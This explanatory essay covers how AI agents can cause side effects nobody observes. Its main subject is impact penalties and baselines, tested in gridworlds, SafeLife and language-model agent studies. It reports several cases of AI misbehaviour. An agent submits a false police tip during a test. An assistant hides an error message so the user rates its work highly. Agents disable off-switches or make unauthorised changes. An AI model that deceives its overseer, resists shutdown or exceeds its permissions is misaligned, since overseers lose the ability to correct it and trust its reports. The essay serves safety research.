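# Side effects an agent cannot observe and how to account for them

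## What makes a side effect unobserved

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to complete a task, such as moving a robot arm or sending an email. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require, and it is negative if it leaves someone worse off. AI safety researchers have studied negative side effects for about a decade, but mostly ones that somebody could see. A side effect is unobserved if neither the agent nor its overseer (the person or system responsible for judging and correcting the agent) can perceive it when the agent acts.

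The textbook case comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room holds many other things the robot could damage, such as sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the robot can cause a lot of destruction for a tiny gain on the task. The paper also treats side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the economist's term for harms to people outside a decision, so an agent has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

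Some recent work draws the line by permission instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests language-model agents on office chores, counts as "collateral damage" any write (such as a sent email, a changed calendar entry or a comment on a ticket) that the user did not authorise. A program can check this from a log of the agent's actions without judging their consequences. The paper measures only breaches of authorisation, not realised harm. An agent can overstep without hurting anyone, for example by adding a welcome but unrequested comment to a ticket, and it can also cause harm, such as poisoning a well, while staying within its permissions.

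Suppose an agent runs the cleaning cycle at a chemical plant. It can have each load of wash water hauled away at a cost of 1, or pour the load for free down an old drain that has no meter and that nobody has forbidden it to use. Each pour has a 0.1 probability of contaminating the aquifer under the plant, and contamination does harm worth 50 on the same scale. Nobody can measure the damage until a year later, at a well.

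### States, observations and beliefs

The usual way to write down such a problem is as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". An MDP of the plant would therefore give the agent the condition of the aquifer at every step, so it could not represent a side effect on the aquifer that the agent fails to observe.

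A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. After each action the agent receives only an observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o) given the action and the state it led to. Many states can produce the same observation, so the agent keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

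The sum makes the prediction by running the old belief forward through the model. The factor O then accounts for what the agent senses, raising the probability of states that fit the observation and lowering the rest. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and it looks different from the other three, which look alike. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities it assigns to being in cells one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. Not seeing the goal is informative because the robot would have seen it from cell three.

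The same rule applies to a pour that starts with a clean aquifer. The prediction step gives a 0.1 probability of contamination. The agent then observes an empty tank, as it would whether or not the solvent reached the aquifer. The factor O is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the belief stays at 0.1 however long the agent looks at the tank. An effect is therefore unobserved, in a fairly exact sense, if everything the agent and the overseer can observe at the time of the action is as probable, or very nearly as probable, with the effect as without it.

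### Off-sensor, delayed and diffuse

An effect is off-sensor when no instrument covers it. For example, a washing machine might leak into the flat below while the owner of that flat is away for the winter. The person upstairs won't discover the leak by waiting. Someone would have to check the flat below or install a sensor there.

AI agents with web access can cause unobserved side effects. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our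 evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms submitted on real websites among four categories of unintended behaviour, and rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The example is imperfect because the submission happened inside Anthropic's own test, where closer monitoring might have caught it. But the test could not observe what happened at the police department, where a detective might have read the tip and spent a day on it.

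A side effect can go unobserved because it is delayed. An electrician leaves a joint slightly loose, the circuit passes inspection, and the joint burns out four years later. Coding assistants may cause a similar delay when they leave technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make software harder to change. The feature works at first, but modifying it later takes extra work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) followed 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved changes to code) in 6,299 GitHub repositories to see what debt they introduced and whether it was still there at the latest revision. Such long follow-up is unusual. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly judged code when the AI generated it or soon after a team adopted the tool. A scan at that point can flag clumsy code, but it cannot measure the hours people will later spend on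 it.

Diffuse effects are too thinly spread to notice in any one case. One car journey adds a little pollution to a city's air, but no doctor could trace harm in anyone's lungs to that journey. A possible AI example comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The comparison took 1,443 procedures, and no single one could have revealed the drop, since doctors find no adenoma in most colonoscopies anyway. A procedure without a find is only about 1.08 times as probable after the drop as before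 it, so seeing one would move an observer from even odds that skills had slipped to 52%.

Whether the software caused the drop, or whether there is a general effect at all, is in dispute. The Polish study was not randomised, so changes in the mix of patients or the season could explain the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of such software, and found no significant loss of skill afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of a find after exposure, divided by the odds before, is 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors and 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish data. These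 intervals overlap, so a modest decline is consistent with both studies, though they counted different growths. Diffuse side effects are hard to detect, so it is not surprising that the existence of this one is still unsettled after thousands of procedures.

An effect can go unobserved for more than one reason. The plant's wash water is off-sensor at the drain, and its effect on the well is delayed. If the same harm of 50 units were spread evenly over 50,000 households, each would lose a thousandth of a unit, and the effect would also be diffuse.

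### Who cannot see it

Sometimes people can observe a side effect that the agent cannot. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The robot was unaware of the mess, but anyone who came home would notice it, so the owner can complain and the manufacturer can change the robot.

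A side effect can be visible to the agent but hidden from its overseer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that runs into an error while installing software for a user. The assistant can redirect the error message so that the user never sees it, and a user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will rate the work highly. The paper's analysis assumes that the agent observes the full state and only the human has partial observations. The agent therefore has the information about the failure, and the difficulty is getting it to the user.

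At the plant, neither the agent nor the manager can observe the aquifer, so even a fully candid agent could report only what it poured and a guess about the effects. Blame and honesty matter less here than they do with the hidden error message. Finding out about the harm requires a model of how solvents move through soil, time for the harm to appear, or someone with an instrument the plant lacks.

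### Seeing an effect without knowing that it is bad

Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect to avoid. In their example, a robot scratches a wall while pushing a box. Its camera picks up the scratch, but the robot may do the same thing next time because nothing in its model marks a scratch as undesirable. The robot lacks knowledge of what people want, whereas at the plant everyone agrees that a contaminated aquifer is bad but nobody can tell whether they have one. A better account of human preferences would therefore help the robot but not the plant agent. A sensor in the aquifer would help only an agent whose model marked contamination as undesirable.

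The scratch comes from a taxonomy that sorts negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Values | Illustration or remark |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is at the critical end |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting fixes a marked wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles that splash pedestrians |
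| Frequency | Common or rare | Pushing a box dirties rugs often only where rugs cover much of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot scratches the wall in only 20% of its slips |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Depends on the agent's sensors and on what its model represents |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Damage that leaves the task intact is harder to identify at design time |

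In this scheme, observability refers only to what the agent itself can observe. An effect can be fully observable, partially observable or unobserved, generally depending on the agent's sensory input and its state representation, meaning the features of the world that its model tracks. The same categories apply to the conditions that trigger an effect. If someone else reports the damage, the agent may need to observe only the trigger. For example, it can learn that driving fast through puddles draws complaints without ever seeing a wet pedestrian. An agent that has to identify side effects on its own needs much broader knowledge of the world. The plant agent observes its trigger, since it knows when it pours, but it doesn't receive the complaint.

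In the 2021 *AI Magazine* version of their article, Saisubramanian and colleagues also classify ten methods for avoiding side effects. Six deal with observable effects. The other four have a dash in the observability column, which stands for indifference to that property, and no method is marked "unobserved". One of the four is their own earlier method, in which the agent need not observe the damage because a feedback mechanism sends it a penalty proportional to the severity. This works if the feedback mechanism can detect the damage, but with wash water it cannot do so for at least a year.

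They leave partially observable settings as an open question and identify one problem. Feedback about damage normally applies to a state, but a POMDP agent has only a belief about which state it is in, and one belief can cover both a state where the action was harmful and one where it was fine. The agent may then receive contradictory feedback for what looks to it like the same situation, and how cautious it becomes depends on how it combines that feedback.

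### Predicting what no instrument records

An agent can still predict a side effect it has no sensor for, because the belief update has a prediction step as well as a sensing step, and prediction works even when sensing adds nothing. Similarly, Lang and colleagues note that a human evaluator who observed nothing could still give correct feedback by working out the expected return of the agent's policy. The evaluator would have to know that policy precisely and reason perfectly about the true dynamics of the environment, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Predicting the effect on a single drain requires less, and a chemist's estimate would be enough.

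With that estimate, hauling has a certain loss of 1 per load, and pouring has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. Hauling is better by 4 per load on average, and the agent can conclude this without ever seeing the aquifer. If p is the probability of contamination, the two options are equal when 50p = 1, or p = 0.02, so the agent only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.02. If its estimate were five times too low, the two options would look equally good.

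But an agent whose model contains no aquifer in effect sets p to zero. It records a reward of 0 for every pour and −1 for every haul, and for a year nothing it observes contradicts that record. Suppose it pours one load a week, each pour carries the same independent risk, and the harms add up. By the time the first pour could show in the well, the agent has made 52 pours with a total expected harm of 260, while avoiding a total haulage penalty of 52. POMDP theory doesn't prevent this, because Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world's behavior, and a belief can assign probability only to states in the model.

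Researchers have taken four broad approaches to this problem. The first subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward, in proportion to how much an action changes the world or the options left open, so that the pour's lower price no longer makes it the best choice, even if nobody mentioned aquifers. The second treats the condition of the aquifer, and what people would want done about it, as hidden facts that the agent should infer from the evidence it has. The third, more cautious approach limits the probability of harm before the agent acts, and would block the pour unless there were good grounds to put the risk below some threshold. The fourth checks for harm afterwards using logs, comparisons and outside auditors, who might sample the well.

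## Penalising change to protect what nobody is watching

At the chemical plant, nobody thought to forbid the agent to use the drain, and nobody can see where it leads. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that correcting the agent's reward after each accident does nothing about side effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Supporters of impact penalties want to cover those too, so instead of listing harms they penalise change itself, or the loss of options. Harmful accidents usually change a lot or rule something out. For example, a broken vase can't hold flowers, and a brewery can't use a contaminated well. An agent penalised for every large change therefore has a reason to avoid the harmful ones, even if nobody told it which ones they are.

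The agent calculates the penalty from its own forecast when it acts, so the penalty can apply even if nobody ever notices the harm. This makes the approach attractive for delayed effects and effects that the agent's sensors miss, where feedback would come too late or not at all.

### A world that looks the same without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed the most ambitious version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They had very powerful AIs in mind. Such an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, and the more powerful it became, the more safety clauses its goal would need. They propose this utility function instead:

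U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI can't offset an enormous impact with enormous success.

They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. An AI has low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

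The two worlds can't be identical, since any action moves some atoms around. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

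R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

An AI that took over the world would have trouble leaving all those facts unchanged. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The list could include next year's groundwater chemistry under the plant, even though no instrument there records it.

Taken literally, though, this formula would measure almost no change from a pour of wash water. Any combination of a billion values has a tiny probability to begin with, so a 0.1 chance of contamination can change that probability only by a tiny amount. Adding up the differences over all combinations, instead of taking the largest, would capture the change.

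Another version of R depends on whether anyone could later work out that the AI had been on. If no trace remains of some supposed inhabitant of 19th-century London, and we can't tell whether they existed, they probably had little impact. To make this precise, Armstrong and Levinstein take everything that is true at some later time, perhaps 50 years on, and imagine an ideal reasoner that receives a growing random sample of it. They measure what proportion of the facts the reasoner needs before X and ¬X differ more than tenfold in how well they predict the data. An AI that has remade the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample gives it away. (The paper sets R equal to this proportion, which has the wrong sign for a penalty, since a larger proportion means less impact.)

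This standard is much stricter than requiring only that today's overseer not notice the harm. The plant's manager can't detect a pour now, but a contaminated well would reveal it later. The standard still misses harms that leave no lasting trace. For example, a false diagnosis could make someone miserable for a month and leave no sign 50 years later.

The approach must also let the AI do useful work. A designer could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI helps. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because one small reduction might take the AI from inaction straight to dangerous action. They prefer to exempt a specific, desired result from the penalty. For example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the recommended stock outperformed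 all the others. The AI can therefore make that result more likely without penalty, while other large changes are still penalised.

Armstrong and Levinstein also recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. This is a problem for diffuse side effects, since each agent's share may be negligible. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch for one particular problem.

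### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, designed a penalty for ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. At each step t the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop the agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase won't outweigh the loss of the vase.

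A simple choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But the agent then pays the maximum for breaking one vase, and has no reason to spare the next 99. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. The term reach(s; x) is the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps from s to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of access across all states, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero loss.

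Suppose a room holds ten vases, each intact or broken, which makes 1,024 possible states. With all ten intact and γ = 1, the agent can reach every state. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999, but the tenth vase adds only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could help but would require information about those values. Their exact method also compares every pair of states, so it works only in very small worlds.

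Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count the effect on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals, stand-in objectives that the agent never has to pursue. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is the "no-op", or doing nothing. The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, numbered by i, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Each term is therefore the amount by which the action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well the agent could do on one goal. The agent's reward becomes

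R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

R is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that it makes no difference whether the auxiliary rewards are in cents or dollars.

Suppose the plant agent's auxiliary goals are to bottle clean water from the well and to paint the fence, and each is worth 100 if the agent leaves the wash water in the tank. Pouring the water out has a 0.1 probability of ruining the bottling, so it lowers the value of that goal to 90 and leaves the fence at 100, which gives a penalty of 10. Leaving out the scaling, and assuming that haulage affects neither goal, the agent will prefer to pay 1 for haulage if λ is above 0.1. Because Q-values include expected future reward, the penalty applies when the agent pours rather than when the well goes bad. But if the agent's model contains no aquifer,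 both values stay at 100 and the penalty is zero. A later section discusses this problem.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would make the agent better able to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not prevent it. Penalising gains discourages the agent from doing this, though Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage desirable changes. Some later work still penalises only harm, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

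### What would have happened anyway

The choice of baseline has a large effect on behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but the world also changes by itself. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it arrives. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

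The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent does not interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is still penalised for the difference after the rescue. It can collect its reward and then remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

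Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. They compare each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

| Baseline | Comparison | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may interfere with natural changes or other people's actions |
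| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to stop a delayed harm it has already set in motion |

The stepwise baseline alone does not penalise delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that later step. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the agent predicts what would follow if it did nothing from now on, predicts what would have followed if it had also skipped its latest action, and compares the two futures.

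Rollouts don't fully solve the problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. An agent that had to fill a leaking tank would likewise have no reason to drain it afterwards. Closing the door does reduce the penalty if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted.

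So some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the original inaction baseline for this reason, and rely on the task reward to protect intended effects. In the conveyor-belt case, the designer could reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. This seems reasonable to me only where the designer can describe the intended effects well, but describing those is easier than describing all the unintended ones.

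Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Under a stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would spill the coffee anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such a driver might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

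### The gridworld tests

Researchers first tested these designs between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues ran a simple learning agent with each combination of baseline and measure, using 20 random seeds. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both led the agent to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions put the rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems. In another room, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner where it would be stuck or to a place where the agent could still move it. The simple measure, which considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, failed there with every baseline, while relative reachability and AUP's measure did nearly as well as possible.

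These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty, the researchers chose the strength β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted, and nobody could choose β that way for a harm that nobody observes.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with a side effect the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They kept a score that fell by 2 for each side effect, but the agent never received it.

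| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
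| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability probably did worse than AUP because of its baseline and because it penalises only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices for both.

The one-step version failed with the off-switch because the agent had two steps in which to disable it. If the agent did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appeared to change very little. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the one-step penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at the paper's discount factor. A one-step penalty can therefore be far too small for an effect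 that takes more than one step to unfold.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replaced the penalty with a bonus. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete a randomly chosen future task, such as reaching a particular state of the world. To prevent interference, they count only future tasks that the agent could also have completed after doing nothing on the current one. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where chance plays no part. They set the bonus as high as they could while the agent still completed its current task, which requires no knowledge of the harm.

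Without the bonus, the agent caused 1 side effect per episode in a vase room, 1 in a box room, 2 in a puzzle where it collected two coins among movable boxes, and 3 in a similar puzzle with three coins. An exact version of the bonus cut this to zero in the first three but ran out of memory on the last. A neural-network approximation handled all four, averaging 0.12, 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state helped only in the vase room. Collecting a coin was already irreversible, so trapping the boxes after that did not reduce this bonus any further.

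### SafeLife

Gridworlds have a few dozen states and usually one thing to break. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward by creating or removing patterns and gets nothing for leaving the fragile green patterns nearby alone. The side-effect score compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent, measuring how much of the pattern would have to move, and how far, to make the two match. They tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In worlds with "spawners", which keep creating new life at random, an agent with this penalty would destroy the spawners rather than let them work, which is the sushi problem again.

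Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward each action would let it attain, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. Training took five million steps in total for most tasks. They generally ran each task on four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds per set, and compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

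| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The simple penalty on changed cells prevented more side effects than AUP in the removal task and in the creation task with more green cells. Both methods did well in the creation task with few green cells. But the simple penalty earned less reward than AUP in all three tasks, and it usually earned none in the task with spawners. Turner and colleagues adjusted AUP's settings only on the easier creation task and reused them on the other three tasks, so the results there don't depend on tuning the penalty to the damage in those tasks.

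But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate set of runs on the easier creation task, AUP's standard settings gave a side-effect score of 2.19, against 4.25 without a penalty, while keeping 98% of the reward. When every episode used a new level, the best version that kept the full reward scored 3.95 against 5.04, a reduction of only 22%. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and raising it to 5 made the agent stop moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the reward to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds.

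### Why a random goal can protect an unknown one

Turner and colleagues argue that preserving the ability to maximise an arbitrary number protects green cells because things that make one goal harder often make many others harder too. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. In the crate gridworld, five random goals were enough for this to work.

A simplified case shows why a few random goals can be enough. Suppose a room can end up in eight arrangements, all equally easy to reach, and an accident would make four of them impossible. A random goal gives each arrangement an independent score between 0 and 1. The accident has a one-half chance of removing the goal's highest-scoring arrangement, which would lower the best score the agent could attain. With five such goals, the chance that the accident lowers the best attainable score for at least one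 is 31/32, or about 97%. The goals don't have to resemble what people want, because by avoiding the accident to protect them, the agent also preserves options that people may need for their real goal.

Reversible actions incur a much smaller penalty. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) proves that if the agent can be certain of getting from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then the best attainable value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k) ÷ (1 − γ). With the SafeLife discount factor of 0.97 and k = 3, this bound is 2.9, compared with a maximum possible value of 33.3. The agent can therefore move a crate and put it back later with little penalty, but may incur a large one for wedging it in a corner.

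The same reasoning suggests that random goals give weak protection against accidents that rule out few arrangements. If an accident rules out only one arrangement in a hundred, the chance that it affects any of five random goals is about 5%. This matters little if people's goal is random too, but people may care intensely about that one arrangement, as they do about clean drinking water. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Harm to somebody else counts only if it changes how well the agent could do on some auxiliary goal.

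### Attempts with language-model agents

Reviews of this work were cautious. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called the first results promising for some types of side effects but said important challenges remained. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still found it hard to define low impact formally. Some researchers have continued to work with small worlds. For instance, the agent in *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a table of how reversible each action is and loses reward for irreversible ones.

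Language-model agents act through tools, such as email programs and databases, and nobody can list every state an office could be in. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the effects of these agents' actions during evaluation. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for example, found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs by 11 frontier models.

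Some newer methods intervene before or during the action. *POLAR* (2026) scores a planned tool call by whether another call could reverse it. A call with a true inverse scores highest, one that the agent can only compensate for scores lower, and one with effects outside the system scores zero. The scores depend on annotations of what each tool does. If nobody had marked the plant's drain as having outside effects, pouring something down it might well pass the check.

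*RLVP* (2026) adds penalties to training. Its agents did system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for results broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. On a harder benchmark, which the small model rarely solved, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The results are good, but they cover only rules that someone had written down.

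*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much influence an agent has over its surroundings, which is closer to attainable utility. But penalising a fall in empowerment would miss some harm. Krakovna and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, and still have as much influence as before.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the most direct descendant of AUP. Its penalty is still the sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline action, but it uses scores from other models instead of Q-values. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in which many choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Over ten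 runs of 100 steps, avoidable violations averaged 21.5% with no penalty. With a target of 10%, violations fell to 10.9% and the game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5.

This makes an AUP-style penalty practical for language models, but it loses much of AUP's appeal for handling unobserved harm, because the five overseers look for kinds of wrongdoing that somebody named in advance, whereas AUP used random goals. The method also adjusts its caution based on observed losses, so if a loss never comes to light, it counts the action as safe and becomes slightly less cautious.

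## Treating unseen effects as hidden facts to infer

The condition of the aquifer is a fact, even if nobody at the plant can observe it. An agent that uses a POMDP can make it part of the hidden state, hold a belief about it, and count possible damage to it in the expected loss of every pour. On this view, an agent with a good model of the world can choose actions in the usual way, with no special penalty for unobserved side effects.

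The case for this approach is strong. An agent that weighs harm instead of change can ignore harmless changes and doesn't have to preserve options that nobody wants. It may also have a reason to investigate. As with any other action, it can weigh the effort of testing the drain against the chance that the result will improve later decisions.

### Pouring, hauling and testing

Suppose the agent doesn't know where the drain leads. If it leads to the aquifer, each pour causes an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5, as before. If it leads to a sealed pit, pouring causes no harm. When the agent assigns probability q to the aquifer, a pour has an expected loss of 5q. Hauling still has a loss of 1, so the agent should pour if q is below 0.2 and haul if q is above it.

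With q = 0.01, the expected loss from a pour is 0.05, so the agent pours. It then observes an empty tank, which is equally probable with either drain, so Bayes' rule leaves q at 0.01. If nobody ever sends it a reading from the well, it will pour every load. With q = 0.5, the expected loss is 2.5, so the agent hauls, which also teaches it nothing about the drain. Two agents with the same sensors and the same correct reasoning can therefore behave in opposite ways indefinitely, because without evidence about the drain, their priors determine what they do.

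Now suppose a plumber can find out for certain where the drain leads by putting dye down it, for a fee of 20. An agent with the result would haul only if the drain is harmful, so at q = 0.5 its expected cost would be 0.5 per load instead of 1. That saving would cover the fee after 40 loads.

| Prior q | Best choice without the test | Expected loss per load | Saving per load with the test | Loads needed to repay 20 |
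|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Pour | 0.05 | 0.04 | 500 |
| 0.2 | Either | 1 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | Haul | 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
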